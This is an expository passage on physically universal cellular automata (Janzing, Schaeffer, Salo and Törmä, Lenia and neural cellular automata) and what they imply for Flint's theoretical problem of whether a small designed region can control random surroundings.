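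Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, had proposed a property that would exclude such universes. An automaton is physically universal if outside machinery can carry out any transformation on any finite region. More exactly, for every finite region R and every function f on its contents, there must be an arrangement e of all the other cells, and a time t, such that

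contents of R after t steps, starting from x in R and e outside = f(x), for every possible x.

The same arrangement has to work whatever R contains. For example, f might rotate the contents of a square by 90 degrees, or turn every "on" cell off and every "off" cell on.

Life fails this test because it destroys information. A lone "on" cell deep inside the region dies at the first step, before anything outside can detect it. A physically universal automaton must therefore be reversible, but reversibility isn't enough. The billiard ball automaton is reversible and can compute, but it also permits walls that nothing can penetrate, move or destroy, so no outside machine could find out what was inside a box made of such walls, or remove the box.

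Schaeffer (2014), in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, the paper that Aaronson's post describes, built an automaton that passes. It uses two-by-two blocks like those of Critters, and its "on" cells behave like particles that travel diagonally. At each step, the contents of opposite corners of a block change places, unless exactly three cells are on, in which case the block stays the same. The effect is that when two particles meet head-on, they turn back a third. To transform a region, Schaeffer's construction works as follows:

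1. The particles in the region fly apart and leave it in four groups.
2. Particles that the designer has placed outside intercept them and arrange the information they carry in a column.
3. A circuit made of further collisions works out what the region originally contained and applies f. It then works out which particles would have to arrive to produce the result.
4. The machinery sends those particles into the region.

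For a 10-by-10 square and a simple f, Schaeffer estimates that this takes about 50,000 steps. The square has 2^100 (about 10^30) possible contents, and one fixed arrangement handles all of them. The arrangement gathers information, calculates and acts, but it follows a circuit the designer worked out beforehand. It never has to identify an unfamiliar object, so it shows very little inner intelligence.

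This still doesn't solve Flint's control problem. In Janzing's definition, the surroundings control a finite region, and the designer sets every relevant cell in those surroundings. Flint's designer sets a small region that has to control random surroundings. Aaronson also calls Schaeffer's construction "wildly sensitive to the tiniest amount of noise", and a controller in Flint's problem would face noise on every side.

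Schaeffer's machine doesn't break the entropy limit either. It can leave the region perfectly tidy, but the particles carry away the information that was there. Every physically universal automaton is reversible, so the limit applies to all of them. Their laws let well-prepared surroundings do anything to a region, but prevent a small region from imposing a picture on random surroundings.

Keeping a picture would be difficult as well. Janzing proved that in a physically universal world no finite program can put a region into a chosen state and guarantee that it stays there forever. If one could, machinery further out would be unable to change the region, which contradicts physical universality. So nobody in such a world could draw a face and seal it permanently behind a wall, as Gwern suggested doing in Life. This doesn't rule out a controller, because Flint needs the face only at one moment.

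Janzing also calculated how easily disorder enters a region of cells. Suppose that a particular arrangement of p cells, the trigger, swaps the contents of a region of n cells with those of a neighbouring region. If coin flips set every cell outside the region, the trigger appears with probability 2^-p, so the region ends up with an entropy of at least n/2^p bits. For a region of 1,000 cells and a trigger of five cells, that is about 31 bits. A region that is easier to operate on is therefore harder to protect from random surroundings.

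### Later constructions and coarse control

Salo and Törmä (2015), in *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, found an example that runs along a single line, with fast and slow particles moving in both directions. They emphasise that the machine doing the transformation is a pattern like any other, so a larger machine can take it apart and reassemble it in any way. *A Physically Universal Turing Machine* (2020) extends the idea to Turing machines and proves that efficient examples exist. But *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?* (2017) shows that the resources needed for a bit-switching task in Schaeffer's automaton must grow at least in proportion to the size of the task.

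In all these constructions the designer sets individual cells, but engineers in our world can't set individual particles. Janzing (2018), in *Simple negative result for physically universal controllers with macroscopic interface*, asked whether a designer who sets only large-scale properties could still carry out every transformation. His designer divides the surroundings into large areas and chooses roughly what share of the cells in each area is in each state.

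A description that gives only the approximate share of "on" cells in each large area of the surroundings can't guarantee that one cell flips while its right-hand neighbour stays the same. Suppose some surroundings that fit the description do produce this result. Shifting them one cell to the right would hardly change the share of "on" cells in any large area, so the shifted surroundings would fit the same description, but they would flip the neighbour.

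People can nevertheless control single atoms, even though their hands are imprecise. Janzing notes that stone tools were good enough to make more precise tools, which eventually led to devices that trap single ions. He suspects that universal control makes sense only for relative positions, such as the distance between two objects. Flint's designer therefore has an advantage over any engineer in our world. An engineer here would need a controller design that works despite small construction errors, or would first have to make tools precise enough to build it.

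### Sturdier patterns in Lenia

JBlack, who doubted that any starting pattern in Life could withstand random surroundings, thought that other automata that can compute are very likely much less fragile. One candidate is Lenia, a continuous relative of Life. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019) uses a version with 256 by 256 cells, each of which holds a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the number rises or falls by a small amount that depends on a weighted average of the cell's surroundings. A commenter on Flint's essay thought an AI might be easier to build in Lenia, because a change to a cell develops over many steps and doesn't wreck a pattern at once.

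Like Life, Lenia isn't reversible. Its standard rule cuts values off at 0 and 1, so two cells at 0.95 and 0.97 that both rise by 0.1 end up at 1, and the difference between them is lost. Experiments in Lenia can test whether less brittle laws make control easier, but they can't show what a controller could do under reversible laws.

Interesting patterns in Lenia are hard to find by hand, so the 2019 work automated the search for as wide a variety as possible. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon and colleagues (2024) set out to find moving patterns that hold together and respond to their surroundings. Their search adjusts both the starting pattern and the update rule. It also introduces controlled disturbances and uses robustness to them as one criterion for what to keep. A commenter on Altair's essay described an earlier presentation of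 this work as learning robust "agents".

The search is relevant to the dispute between Flint and itaibn0 because it supplies the intelligence, so the resulting pattern needs no computer inside it. If such patterns can survive obstacles they didn't meet during the search, then robustness doesn't require reasoning, at least under some laws of physics. That would support Ngo's suspicion that whatever protects an AI could protect something simpler.

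It would still fall well short of a controller, because surviving an obstacle is much easier than clearing a whole grid and drawing a chosen picture on it. The search also selects the laws, whereas Flint fixes them in advance and lets the designer choose only the contents of the corner.

Flint had already made this objection to another example. Evan Hubinger, who comments as evhub, asked whether he had seen *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, in which a small neural network serves as the update rule and training adjusts it until the cells grow into a target image, such as a lizard. Flint called the work "totally wild", but noted that it optimizes the automaton's rules, not a construction within it. The rule that every cell follows encodes the lizard, so getting a different image would mean changing that rule across the whole grid. Flint's controller has to store its image in the corner and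 produce it across the grid under a rule that doesn't encode it.
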